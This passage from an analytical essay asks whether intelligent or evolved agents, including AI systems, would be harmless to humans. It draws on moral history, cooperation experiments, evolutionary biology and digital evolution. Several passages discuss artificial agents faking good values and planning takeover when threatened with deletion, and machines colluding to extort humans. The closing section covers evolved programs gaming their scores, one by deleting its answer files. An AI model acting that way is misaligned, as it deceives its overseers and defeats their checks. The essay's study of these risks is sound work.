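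Being useful to humans has not protected animals very well. There are so many chickens only because people want to eat them, and most live for a few weeks in crowded sheds. If a powerful agent had a use for humans, it might keep us alive but still confine or harm us.

Slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships across the Atlantic, and those Africans could reason and object as well as the traders could. So although humans, unlike chickens, can talk, make agreements and object to their treatment, other rational agents might not respect them for it.

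People also protect some weaker creatures even when they have to give something up to do so. Most countries gave up commercial whaling in the 1980s, and several whale populations have recovered since. The whales could do nothing to bring this about and were lucky that enough people had come to care about them. A guarantee that rational agents would be harmless to humans could not depend on such luck.

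### Reason and the widening of moral concern

The abolition of slavery is also one of the best examples of moral progress, because people who had once accepted slavery came to think it was wrong. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer suggests that reason helps produce such changes. Someone who wants a group to accept a decision must offer reasons that could persuade the others. "I should get more because I am me" persuades nobody, so people appeal to rules that apply to everyone in the group. Then someone asks why the rules should stop at the edge of the tribe, or of the species. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it may carry us further than we meant to go.

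In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that reason contributed to a long decline in violence. Homicide rates in European countries fell between tenfold and fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century, and governments abolished slavery and judicial torture. Pinker also credits stronger states, trade, the growing influence of women, and wider contact with other people through reading and travel. He thinks reason helped because practice in abstract thinking makes it easier to see a dispute from the other side.

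Some of this history is disputed. Pinker's figures for prehistoric sites suggest that war caused about 15% of deaths, while Gómez and colleagues found that killings of all kinds caused about 2%. Gómez and colleagues think their figure is lower because they included more populations and gave more weight to larger samples. *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees*, a 2020 study of a mass killing in Spain, notes that researchers have given up the idea of a peaceful past but still disagree about how violent hunter-gatherers were. If Gómez and colleagues are right, violence rose for much of history before it fell.

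The decline in war is less certain than the decline in murder, because a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths. In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before we could statistically distinguish it from chance.

Even if both declines are real, it is hard to tell how much reason contributed to them. States deter violence by punishing it, and trade makes peace more profitable, so both could reduce violence without changing people's goals. Moral concern has also widened very unevenly. People slaughter roughly ten times as many land animals each year as they did in the early 1960s, although Singer and others have argued against it for most of that time.

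Singer's explanation also depends on people having to justify themselves to one another. Animals can't ask for a justification, which may partly explain why they have gained so little. An agent that didn't need our consent would never have to persuade us. It could admit that a boundary between itself and us was arbitrary and still not care about us.

### Intelligence and cooperation in experiments

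Experiments can come closer to isolating the effect of intelligence than historical trends, which have too many causes. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave 130 people, mostly students at the University of Warwick, a test in which they completed visual patterns. They split the participants at about the median score and brought the two halves back on another day to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Few participants realised that the researchers had grouped them by intelligence.

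In each round, two players earned 48 units each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player earned 12. After every round, the pair had a 75% chance of playing again, so a game lasted four rounds on average. When a game ended, everyone moved on to a new partner.

Both groups began by cooperating at similar rates. As the session went on, cooperation in the higher-scoring group rose to between 80% and 90%, while in the lower-scoring group it stayed at about 40%. Much of the difference came from players in the lower-scoring group who defected just after both partners had cooperated, giving up a profitable arrangement for 2 extra units. In other sessions that mixed high and low scorers, cooperation rose among both.

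This is good evidence that intelligence can promote cooperation, but it doesn't show that the high scorers were kinder. When the researchers asked participants whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. Cooperating was also a much better strategy. The researchers estimate that in the last games, a high scorer who cooperated until the partner defected could expect about 47 units a round, compared with 33 for one who always defected.

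The researchers also ran sessions with 110 other participants in which the chance of another round was only 50%, so that a game lasted two rounds on average. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of high scorers. In theory, players could still have gained by cooperating. By the test for repeated games in the previous section, a player whose partner would retaliate permanently does at least as well by cooperating if the chance of another round is at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08. But players could not count on finding a cooperative partner. Given how the high scorers behaved, always defecting and cooperating conditionally both earned about 30 units a round. The high scorers' intelligence had made them better at finding profitable strategies, and the researchers estimate that 60% of them always defected.

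In those games, neither player knew who was cleverer. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) used the same payoffs and a 75% chance of another round, but showed some players their own test score and their partner's approximate score. Players who saw that they had the higher score were about 12 percentage points less likely to start by cooperating (their odds of doing so fell by almost 80%), and the effect grew with the gap between the scores. Their lower-scoring partners lost money as a result, but the higher-scoring players did not gain significantly. Lambrecht and colleagues think the cleverer players did not trust the others to understand the game.

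The researchers saw a similar pattern in a game where two players earn money only if they settle on one of two outcomes, and each prefers a different one. Players who knew they had the higher score insisted on their own favourite more often. This pattern disappeared when the researchers cut the payoff for accepting the other player's favourite from 25 to 12, perhaps because the cleverer players expected more resistance.

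The players in all these experiments had equal power under the rules. Nobody could remove a partner and keep the whole payoff, the option that makes attacking attractive to a much stronger agent. Even the small gap in ability between two students reduced trust once the players could see it, and the gap between people and machines might become far larger.

### Do experts in ethics behave better?

If moral reasoning made people good, professional ethicists should behave unusually well. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) review their studies comparing ethicists with other professors on whether they voted, answered emails from students, gave blood and kept in touch with their mothers. They also counted the cups left behind at philosophy conferences and the books missing from university libraries. Ethics books were about one and a half times as likely to be missing as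 other philosophy books.

*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) reports that across 17 measures and about 18,000 observations, ethicists broke the norm in question 20.8% of the time, and other philosophers 21.1%. Ethicists held stricter moral views. For example, 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of those professors, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper presents its results as a challenge to the view that explicit reasoning has much influence on what people do.

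The challenge is limited because most of the acts were minor, one research group did all the studies in the review, and everyone in the comparison was highly educated. Moral reasoning might improve people a great deal in their youth but little after they become professors. Still, the studies show that someone can be very good at moral reasoning without behaving especially well.

Reasoning can still change what people do. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* describes a study that Schwitzgebel ran with Singer and the philosopher Brad Cokelet. After students attended a class on the ethics of eating animals, meat fell from 52% to 45% of their meal-plan spending. The researchers followed their purchases for two months and saw no sign of that share rising again. Many of the students probably disliked cruelty already, and the class may have persuaded them that eating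 meat involved it. The same class would have given a student indifferent to suffering no reason to change.

### Aaronson's argument from education

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson draws a more hopeful lesson from the human record. He disputes the practical form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that real agents will show little link between intelligence and good goals.

1. If the practical form is true, education makes people better at getting what they want but does not improve what they want.
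2. Education has improved what people want. It has widened their sympathies and helped to end slavery and emancipate women.

Conclusion: the practical form is false.

Aaronson accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, just as some brilliant people care mainly about heroin. But he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals to that degree, a view he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He still puts the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction at about 2%.

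He also describes the Second World War as a huge test of the orthogonality thesis, and argues that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer people. He says the Nazis with doctorates were mostly second-rate, and that better scientists such as Max Planck and David Hilbert despised Hitler's ideas.

But the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union, which did most of the land fighting against Germany. The harmlessness claim also covers anyone as rational as a human being, not only people as brilliant as Hilbert. People can be second-rate beside Planck and still reason far better than average. Of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, eight had doctorates.

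*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a LessWrong post, argues for a view similar to Aaronson's, which its author reached independently. A commenter on the post suggested that many failures of cooperation come from stupidity and not just malice. If so, education could improve society without changing anyone's goals, by helping people get what they already want without hurting one another. This would explain some of the progress Aaronson describes, though probably not all of it.

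The main problem is the first premise. Someone can believe that education improves people's goals and still doubt that intelligence would improve the goals of a very different kind of agent. Schools teach children who already have social emotions, were raised by parents among other people, and will live with others about as powerful as themselves. Teachers also choose what to teach. A mathematics textbook in Nazi Germany asked pupils to calculate how much the state spent on disabled people, which taught contempt for disabled people along with arithmetic.

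Suppose, as a crude model, that an agent's concern for strangers equals its fellow feeling multiplied by how far its reasoning extends that feeling. If a person's fellow feeling is 1 and education raises the multiplier from 2 to 10, the person's concern rises from 2 to 10. The same education would leave the concern of an agent with no fellow feeling at 0. Nearly everyone except psychopaths has some fellow feeling, so a survey of ordinary people would show that better reasoners care more about strangers, but it would not show how reasoning affects an agent that starts with none.

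AI systems that learn from human writing may absorb human concerns along with human knowledge, as Aaronson could reply, but their good goals would then come from us and not from their intelligence. An agent that evolved in a computer without human influence would not have that advantage.

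## What natural selection favours, and what values it leaves behind

An agent that evolved without human influence might still acquire fellow feeling through natural selection, as humans did. The evolutionary argument for harmlessness depends on this happening, and on the fellow feeling extending to humans and lasting. Biologists have worked out in some detail the conditions under which selection favours kindness, and these conditions also largely determine who receives it.

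### From fitness to values

Natural selection makes traits that raise fitness in an environment more common there, whether they are kind or cruel. It shapes values by spreading particular drives, such as hunger and affection, and almost never a wish to leave descendants.

A reed warbler, for example, feeds any gaping mouth in its nest. The mouth usually belongs to its own chick, so this drive is a good proxy for raising offspring. But if a cuckoo has laid an egg there, the young cuckoo pushes out the warbler's eggs, and the warbler keeps feeding the cuckoo even as it grows much larger than its host.

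*Extraordinary siblings*, an article on kinship in animals and people, describes organisms as built to maximise fitness in their ancestral environments. Surroundings can change much faster than drives, so an organism's drives may not maximise its fitness in its current environment.

### Whom evolved kindness covers

Natural selection can favour kindness, even though a helper lowers its own chances of surviving and reproducing to raise another's. If animals meet at random, those that accept help and never give any leave more descendants than the helpers, which eventually die out. Several mechanisms can prevent this.

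One is kinship. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, explains that when an animal saves a close relative's life, the relative may carry the same genes for helping and pass them on. In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton expressed this idea as a rule. Selection favours helping when

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a given gene through common descent. It is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins.

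Suppose that helping leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and gives the recipient three more. If the recipient is a full sibling, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours helping. If the recipient is a cousin, 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, which is less than 1, so selection does not favour helping. A cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring for selection to favour it.

Long-tailed tits whose nests have failed often help to feed a relative's chicks. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that the helpers were less likely to survive as a result. Biologists still argue about how general Hamilton's rule is. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, treats it as one of a family of rules, with more complicated ones for cases in which the effects of helping don't add up. But on the simple rule,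 kinship gives no reason to help a stranger, because when *r* is 0, no benefit to the stranger is large enough for selection to favour helping.

Unrelated animals can also gain by returning favours, which biologists call direct reciprocity. A vampire bat starves if it fails to feed for two or three nights, and bats that have fed well bring up blood for hungry companions, especially those that have fed them before. Selection can favour such helping if the chance of another meeting is greater than *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the helper loses and *b* is what the recipient gains. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, the chance must be greater than 1/3. The same reasoning applies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the bats need no foresight because selection has already favoured the ones that behave this way.

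Reciprocity can even favour forgiveness. Two animals that always retaliate may get stuck in a feud after a single mistake, so in simple models animals do better if they overlook some refusals to help, about two in three with these numbers. But direct reciprocity covers only those who are likely to come back and able to help in return, which leaves out travellers, the dying and anyone too weak to be of use.

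Reputation can protect strangers who will never repay the favour, including members of other species. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off larger fish but would rather bite off their mucus. It bites less when other potential clients are watching, because they avoid cleaners they have seen cheat. Selection can favour this behaviour, called indirect reciprocity, if the chance of knowing another animal's reputation is greater than *c*/*b*. Indirect reciprocity does not protect victims whom nobody sees, or whose treatment the onlookers do not care about.

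Helping can evolve without family ties or good memories. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the most general form of Hamilton's rule also covers relatedness that does not come from kinship. Helping can spread as long as its benefits go mostly to other helpers, a pattern known as assortment. This may happen because the young settle near their parents, or because carriers of a gene can recognise one another. Such recognition can also be deadly, as in some fire ant colonies, where workers with one variant of a gene kill queens that lack it, apparently identifying them by smell.

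Finally, helpers may spread even if they do worse than cheats within every group, because groups with many helpers grow faster. In one simple model, a group splits in two when it reaches *n* members, and the new group replaces one of the *m* groups in the population. Selection then favours helping if the recipient's gain divided by the helper's loss, *b*/*c*, is greater than 1 + *n*/*m*. With 20 groups of up to 10 animals, the threshold is 1.5, so help that gives the recipient three times what the helper loses can spread. If the groups can grow to 100 animals, the threshold rises to 6 and that help can no longer spread.

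According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, group selection is most effective when groups are small and made up of close relatives, few animals move between them, and failed groups die out completely. Most biologists think this combination is rare in nature. Where it does occur, helping spreads because groups of helpers replace other groups, so the helping doesn't extend to members of those other groups.

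### Killing infants, siblings and neighbours

The same reasoning explains why some social animals kill their own kind. In the 1970s, the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy studied langur monkeys at Mount Abu in India. When a new male took over a troop of females, he often killed their infants. A female is unlikely to conceive while she is nursing, and the male might have only a few years before a rival drove him out. Hrdy proposed that infanticide let him father more offspring in that time.

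Critics thought the killings might be accidents or a result of overcrowding. In 1999, Carola Borries and colleagues published DNA tests on wild langurs in Nepal. The attackers were unrelated to the infants they attacked and were the likely fathers of the mothers' next infants, as Hrdy's explanation predicted.

Close kinship doesn't always prevent killing either. Verreaux's eagle, an African species, usually lays two eggs, and the first chick to hatch nearly always kills the other. The ornithologist Valerie Gargett recorded one chick pecking its sibling 1,569 times in three days.

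Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favour a chick that kills its sibling. Suppose the elder chick has a 50% chance of surviving if it shares the nest and an 80% chance if it is alone, while the younger has a 40% chance if it isn't attacked. Killing the younger chick raises the elder's chance by 30 percentage points and costs the younger its 40. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the younger chick's loss counts as only 20 points. The elder's gain is larger, so selection favours the killing.

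Hostility to neighbours can also raise fitness. The chimpanzees of Ngogo, in Uganda, jointly attacked neighbouring groups, killed many of their members and took over territory. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* reports that the Ngogo females then had more offspring and that more of their infants survived. The extra food from the new territory probably helped, and fewer neighbours were left to kill the infants. Chimpanzees need reliable allies for such attacks, so cooperation within the group made the killing possible.

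The Ngogo chimpanzees later split into two groups, and members of one killed members of the other (Dunn, *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?*, 2026). By April 2026, they were known to have killed seven adult males and 17 infants (Hindustan Times, *Animals in combat mode*, 2026). Belonging to the same group had protected these males from their killers until the group split.

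Selection does not always produce hostility to outsiders. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* notes that bonobos often spend long periods with members of other groups, and that clear evidence of lethal attacks or infanticide had been lacking before the incident it reports. *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, a review of peaceful meetings between primate groups, describes how behaviour towards outsiders depends heavily on circumstances. Diana monkeys are more aggressive towards their neighbours where the population is dense. Male chimpanzees tend to be peaceful towards strange females that show signs of being fertile, and are more likely to attack those that don't.

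### Darwin's hive-bees

These animals cannot reflect on what they do. One might hope that with human-level intelligence they would see that killing is wrong and stop. Charles Darwin considered a case like this in *The Descent of Man* (1871).

Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as well developed as ours. It would remember times when a brief impulse, such as hunger, had overcome its more lasting social instincts, and feel dissatisfied. Once it had language, its community could tell it how to behave, and habit would strengthen its obedience. But he did not think its moral sense would be the same as ours.

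That was the point of Darwin's remark that if people were raised like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Real worker bees drive the males out of the hive in autumn, when they are no longer needed and would eat the winter stores. A reflective being with the same instincts might feel guilty about sparing her brother, and the rest of the hive would blame her for it. Thinking harder about her duty could make her more determined to carry it out, whether or not she was missing some moral truth.

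Darwin observed that even when social instincts produce kindness, they extend only to "those of the same association", not to the whole species.

A defender of the evolutionary route could reply that beings like these would never become as rational as humans. Human-level intelligence may evolve only in animals that have long childhoods, know one another individually and trade favours, and such animals may always become kind. Nobody can rule this out. However, octopuses show that considerable intelligence can evolve without much social life, though they are far from human-level rationality. They solve puzzles and learn quickly, yet most live alone and many eat other octopuses.

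### When the unit of selection changes

Experimenters can change which behaviours spread by breeding from whole groups instead of from the best individuals. In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade did this with flour beetles, which eat one another's eggs and young. He bred one set from the groups that grew largest and another from the groups that stayed smallest. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds of selection, the first set averaged 178 beetles per group and the second averaged 20.

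Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) note in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* that when Wade selected individual beetles to increase population size, the next generation had fewer beetles. Individuals can do well at the expense of others, so breeding from the most successful ones may shrink the population.

A selector can also badly misjudge what a criterion will produce. When Wade selected for small groups of beetles, some populations became less fertile, as a person might expect, but others developed more slowly, and some became more cannibalistic. All of these changes kept the groups small, so all met his criterion.

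Hens are a more encouraging example. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the hens that lay the most eggs are also the nastiest, and they peck and cannibalise the others. Suppose the best layer in a cage of nine lays 20 more eggs a year than average, but her pecking makes each of the other eight lay 5 fewer. She lowers the cage's output by (8 × 5) − 20 = 20 eggs a year. A breeder who chose the best individual layers would pick her, while one who chose the best cages would tend to reject her and her family.

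Muir (1996) housed each sire's daughters together and kept or rejected them as a group (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). Yearly mortality in these cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days, and eggs per hen from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

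In a later experiment, Muir bred quail for body weight in groups of 16. Ellen and colleagues report that when he took into account each bird's effect on its companions, weight rose significantly over six generations and slightly fewer birds died. When he ignored those effects, more birds died and weight fell slightly, though the fall could have been due to chance.

These experiments are good evidence that the right kind of selection can quickly make animals much less harmful to one another. But Muir's hens were sisters or half-sisters, so kinship and group selection worked together, and the procedure did not reward mildness towards animals outside the cage. The results also depend on conditions. In a commercial trial that Ellen and colleagues describe, hens bred for survival outlived unselected hens by 13 days in the first generation and 19 in the sixth, but died 12 days sooner in the fifth.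 Survival among hens of the same generation differed by 20% between two locations.

### What sugar and contraception show about proxies

The human taste for sugar evolved as a proxy for finding calories, but people can now satisfy it with saccharin, which is about 300 times as sweet as sugar and provides no energy. Learning why the taste evolved does not usually make people want the calories instead.

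Contraception is a more striking case because it affects reproduction itself. Our ancestors had children because they wanted sex and became attached to the resulting babies, so they didn't need a separate wish to have as many descendants as possible. People now use contraception to have sex without having children. According to the United Nations, more than half of all countries have birth rates too low to keep their populations steady without immigration. Men who wanted to maximise their fitness would compete to donate to sperm banks.

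People needed intelligence to invent saccharin and reliable contraception. A less intelligent species would have kept satisfying its drives for sweetness and sex in the old ways, and those drives would have kept raising its fitness. The evolutionary route to harmlessness requires kindness to last as agents become more capable, but these cases show that greater capability can stop a drive from having the results it used to have.

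Agents that evolved alongside people and did better when people thanked them might come to want people's welfare, or they might come to want thanks. As long as the only way to get thanks was to help someone, both drives would lead to the same helpful behaviour, so that behaviour would not reveal which drive an agent had. A more capable agent that wanted thanks could make machines that thanked it all day, or confine people and train them to be grateful.

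Proxies can also make agents kinder than selection required. People seem to recognise their siblings partly by growing up with them, so they can feel the same attachment to an adopted brother. Concern that evolved among allies and relatives can extend to whales. Human kindness to outsiders therefore gives some support to the harmlessness claim, but anyone defending it would have to show that other agents' proxies would also make them kinder to us than selection required.

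### Kindness as an accident of ancestry

If Anyone Builds It argues that human kindness depended on the problems our ancestors faced and the brains they had at the time. On this account, friendship traces back distantly to the need for allies in a tribe, and romantic love to our mating patterns. These feelings broadened into general goodwill because our ancestors were not yet clever enough to solve the same problems by explicit reasoning.

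A species that was good at mathematics before it began to live in larger groups might have evolved feelings that matched relatedness more exactly. Its members might care about one individual because they shared 50% of their ancestry, and care much less about another who shared 12.5%. They could form alliances by explicit agreement and never feel affection for anyone unrelated to them. Intelligent creatures with family ties like those of ants might have even less need for friendship with outsiders.

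Accidents of history also shaped human values. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that Christian universalism, the belief that God created everyone and that all are equal in heaven's eyes, played an important part in ending slavery, and that people probably would not have developed such strong moral universalism without it. This may underestimate how easily humans arrive at the idea. In China, Mozi argued for impartial concern for everyone in the fifth century BC, and the Stoics of Greece and Rome thought of all people as members of one community. But they all had human brains and childhoods, so these examples do not show that a different kind of mind would reach the same idea.

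*If Anyone Builds It* says it would be sad but not shocking if only 1% of alien species cared about beings like us. That figure is a guess, and nobody has the evidence to make a better one, because humans are the only known case.

### The case for convergence

Evolution repeats itself when different species face similar problems. Sharks and dolphins evolved streamlined bodies independently, and birds and bats evolved wings. Cooperation may be a problem of this kind. Hamilton's rule and the conditions for reciprocity contain only costs, benefits and probabilities, so they apply to anything that reproduces, including software. If only a few strategies can sustain a society, many societies may end up with similar norms.

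In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) applies this idea to artificial agents. She argues that any sufficiently intelligent social being is likely to adopt certain norms because they are stable strategies for cooperation and survival. These norms would be robust enough for rational agents to accept if the agents had to cooperate to survive, even if the norms were not objective truths independent of all agents. Her argument can be set out as follows.

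1. Agents that must cooperate to survive face similar problems, whatever they are made of.
2. Certain moral norms solve these problems, so sufficiently intelligent social agents tend to adopt them.
3. Artificial agents could live in a society where cooperation stays mutually beneficial.

Conclusion: artificial agents could evolve or adopt moral values that fit with ours.

Sekatskaya calls the result a Human-Friendly Digital Moral Sense if it also includes a robust disposition to care for humanity. Artificial agents might discover it or inherit it from earlier models that learned human morality from human writing. She points out that people obey their moral rules much more often than they would if they calculated selfishly. She also agrees with Singer that moral concern can widen, so humans and digital minds could come to extend it to each other.

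She also considers why a superintelligent agent that could rewrite itself would keep this moral sense once it stood in the agent's way. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make us stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. We would refuse to take it, like Gandhi in Yudkowsky's example, and she thinks an artificial agent that wholeheartedly identified with its concern for people would refuse too.

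This is a good reason to think an individual agent could keep its kindness, but a population can lose a trait without any of its members choosing to give it up. Some cave fish, for example, descend from fish that could see but lost their eyes over many generations in the dark. Suppose one artificial agent in a million lacks concern for people, and agents like it leave 1% more copies in each generation because they use no resources on us. Even if every other agent refused the pill, these agents would make up half the population after about 1,400 generations, which would take less than two months if a generation took an hour.

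### Would humans be inside the circle?

Sekatskaya limits her conclusion to "a society of agents where cooperation remains mutually beneficial". For humans to be safe, cooperation must benefit the artificial agents when they deal with us, not only when they deal with one another. Her example of a norm that any social species is likely to adopt is a rule against killing members of one's own group, which Ngogo chimpanzees could follow while still killing their neighbours.

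Groups that converge on the same norms can still fight each other. Pavement ants in neighbouring colonies have the same instincts, including loyalty to their colony, and large numbers of them die fighting each other over territory. Artificial agents might develop loyalty, honesty and fairness exactly like ours but apply them only to each other.

Kin selection would probably not favour helping humans. Two identical copies of a program have a relatedness of 1, so under Hamilton's rule, selection favours help between them whenever it adds more to the recipient's reproduction than it takes from the helper's. Their relatedness to humans is 0. Kin selection could therefore make artificial agents extremely generous to their own copies without giving them any concern for people.

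Direct reciprocity could lead agents to help us for as long as we had something to offer. If an agent gives up 1 unit of benefit to help a person, and the person's help in return is worth 3 units, reciprocity can evolve when the chance of another meeting is more than 1/3. But if machines can supply most of what people supply, human help might be worth only 1.05 units more than the alternative, and the chance would have to be over 95%. If the difference is less than 1 unit, reciprocity can't evolve this way even when the two are certain to meet again.

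Reputation offers more hope, because the protected party doesn't have to be useful. People distrust someone who tortures dogs, which gives dogs some protection. Artificial agents might similarly refuse to deal with an agent that harmed humans, but only if they cared how it treated us or took that as a sign of how it would treat them. People rarely distrust someone for eating chicken, even though the chicken fares no better than the tortured dog.

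Selection between groups could favour concern for humans if mixed groups of people and machines did better than groups of machines alone. If people slowed their group down, selection would work against including them.

A relationship that benefits both partners may also leave the weaker one worse off than we would accept. Some ants protect aphids from predators and feed on the sugary liquid that aphids produce. Both benefit, since the aphids often survive better with this protection. But the ants may also bite off the aphids' wings, drug them with chemicals that slow their walking, and eat some when they have more aphids than they need. A relationship like this between machines and people could be stable and benefit both, yet still harm people and restrict their freedom.

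Sekatskaya does not think that agents that evolved human-level rationality would automatically be kind to humans. She argues that an artificial agent would keep human-friendly values only if they were part of its own identity and it had legal rights, including protection from changes to its mind without its consent. She expects agents threatened with deletion to fake good values and plan a takeover. On her view, whether the agents are harmless depends on how people treat them as well as on how they evolved.

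Artificial agents that evolved real affection for people while people were useful might also keep it afterwards, just as humans still enjoy sweetness now that sugar is cheap. This is probably the best hope that convergence offers. But sugar has been cheap for only a few centuries, which is little time for selection to act on a species with generations of about 25 years. Artificial agents could reproduce much faster, so if affection for humans put them at a disadvantage, it might not last long unless something continued to reward it.

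## Experiments that evolve agents inside computers

Researchers have evolved simple artificial agents for decades, so evidence about selection can come from computers as well as animals. No experiment has yet evolved an agent with human-level rationality from scratch, but existing experiments can show when selection favours cooperation among programs and how well evolved behaviour matches what the experimenters wanted.

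Each experiment repeats the same cycle of scoring, copying and small random changes. For example, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly might consist of four numbers, its chances of cooperating after each possible result of the last round. If forgiving programs score higher, the next generation will contain more of them, and the random changes will make some of the copies a little more forgiving than their parents. After hundreds of generations, the best programs may be very different from any the researchers would have written.

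*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes two common kinds of selection. In one, researchers write a fitness function, a formula that scores every program, as a horse breeder might time each horse. In the other, programs compete for memory or processing time, and those that copy themselves fastest become common without anyone scoring them.

### Tit for tat and extortion

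Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first had 14 entries. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It also won the second, which had 63 entries, although the entrants already knew of its success.

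In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving programs working again and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns. It did well against the original programs because they cooperated 75% of the time. When the researchers gave each move a 1% chance of being reversed, cooperation fell to 65% and tit for tat, which retaliates even when a defection is accidental, dropped out of the top ten.

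People wrote the programs in Axelrod's tournaments, but Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament of 272 programs, some of them evolved. Six of the top seven had evolved. The top programs cooperated with one another but appeared to exploit weaker ones. Axelrod got a similar result in 1987, when he evolved strategies against a fixed set of eight opponents. Most came to resemble tit for tat, but in 11 of 40 runs the evolved strategies did considerably better by attacking first and then exploiting opponents that didn't retaliate.

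In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player can force its opponent to accept an unfair share of the rewards. One of the strategies they described in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperate, 1/2 after only the opponent attacks, 7/26 after only the extortioner attacks, and 0 after both attack. In a long game, whatever the opponent does, the players' average scores satisfy

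extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1).

An opponent averages 1 if it always attacks and about 1.91 if it always cooperates, in which case the extortioner averages about 3.73. An opponent that adjusts its play to raise its own score will therefore end up cooperating, even though the extortioner takes three quarters of their combined gain.

But two extortioners earn only 1 each when they meet, so extortion does worse as it becomes more common. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that extortion succeeds only in very small populations. In larger ones, selection favours generous strategies, which reward cooperation and punish attacks only mildly. When cooperation breaks down, a generous player loses more than its opponent, but the difference can't be too large. When selection is weak in a population of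 *N* players, the opponent must lose at least (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1) times as much as the generous player. That is 51% as much when *N* = 100, 58% when *N* = 10, and 100% when *N* = 2, so a player in a population of two can't be generous at all. It does well there by beating the only other player, but in a large population it needs a high score against everyone.

*Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games* (2021) reports that large populations favour generosity but having many players in each game works against it, and that generous strategies almost disappear in groups of ten. A player that stops cooperating to punish one cheat also hurts everyone else in the group.

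Retaliation deters an attacker only if enough rounds remain, but long games don't always favour generosity. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games between people and computer programs. When the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

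Extortion can also last if extortioners avoid exploiting each other. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) found that strategies like Press and Dyson's can be stable if the players using them can recognise one another and exploit everyone else. Artificial agents could easily tell each other from humans, so they might cooperate among themselves and extort us.

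Humans and machines would also be separate populations. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) reports that, in this case, extortion can emerge in the population that evolves more slowly, while the faster one adapts to its demands. Machines might evolve faster than people, which would put us in the stronger position. But a machine could also commit to a fixed strategy and wait for us to adapt, as people did in the laboratory.

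### Programs that defeated the purpose of their score

In these games, the score is exactly what the researchers want to study. When they instead want an evolved program to do something useful, they need a score that measures it, and the programs that evolve often get high scores without doing the job. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of such surprises, some from the 1990s.

In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, scoring them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved tall, rigid bodies and reached high speeds by falling over instead of walking. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and it quickly achieved nearly perfect scores. It applied a force too large for the computer to store, which the simulator sometimes recorded as zero and therefore scored as perfectly gentle.

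Other researchers used evolution to repair faulty software, and scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring system then gave perfect marks to that program and all the others.

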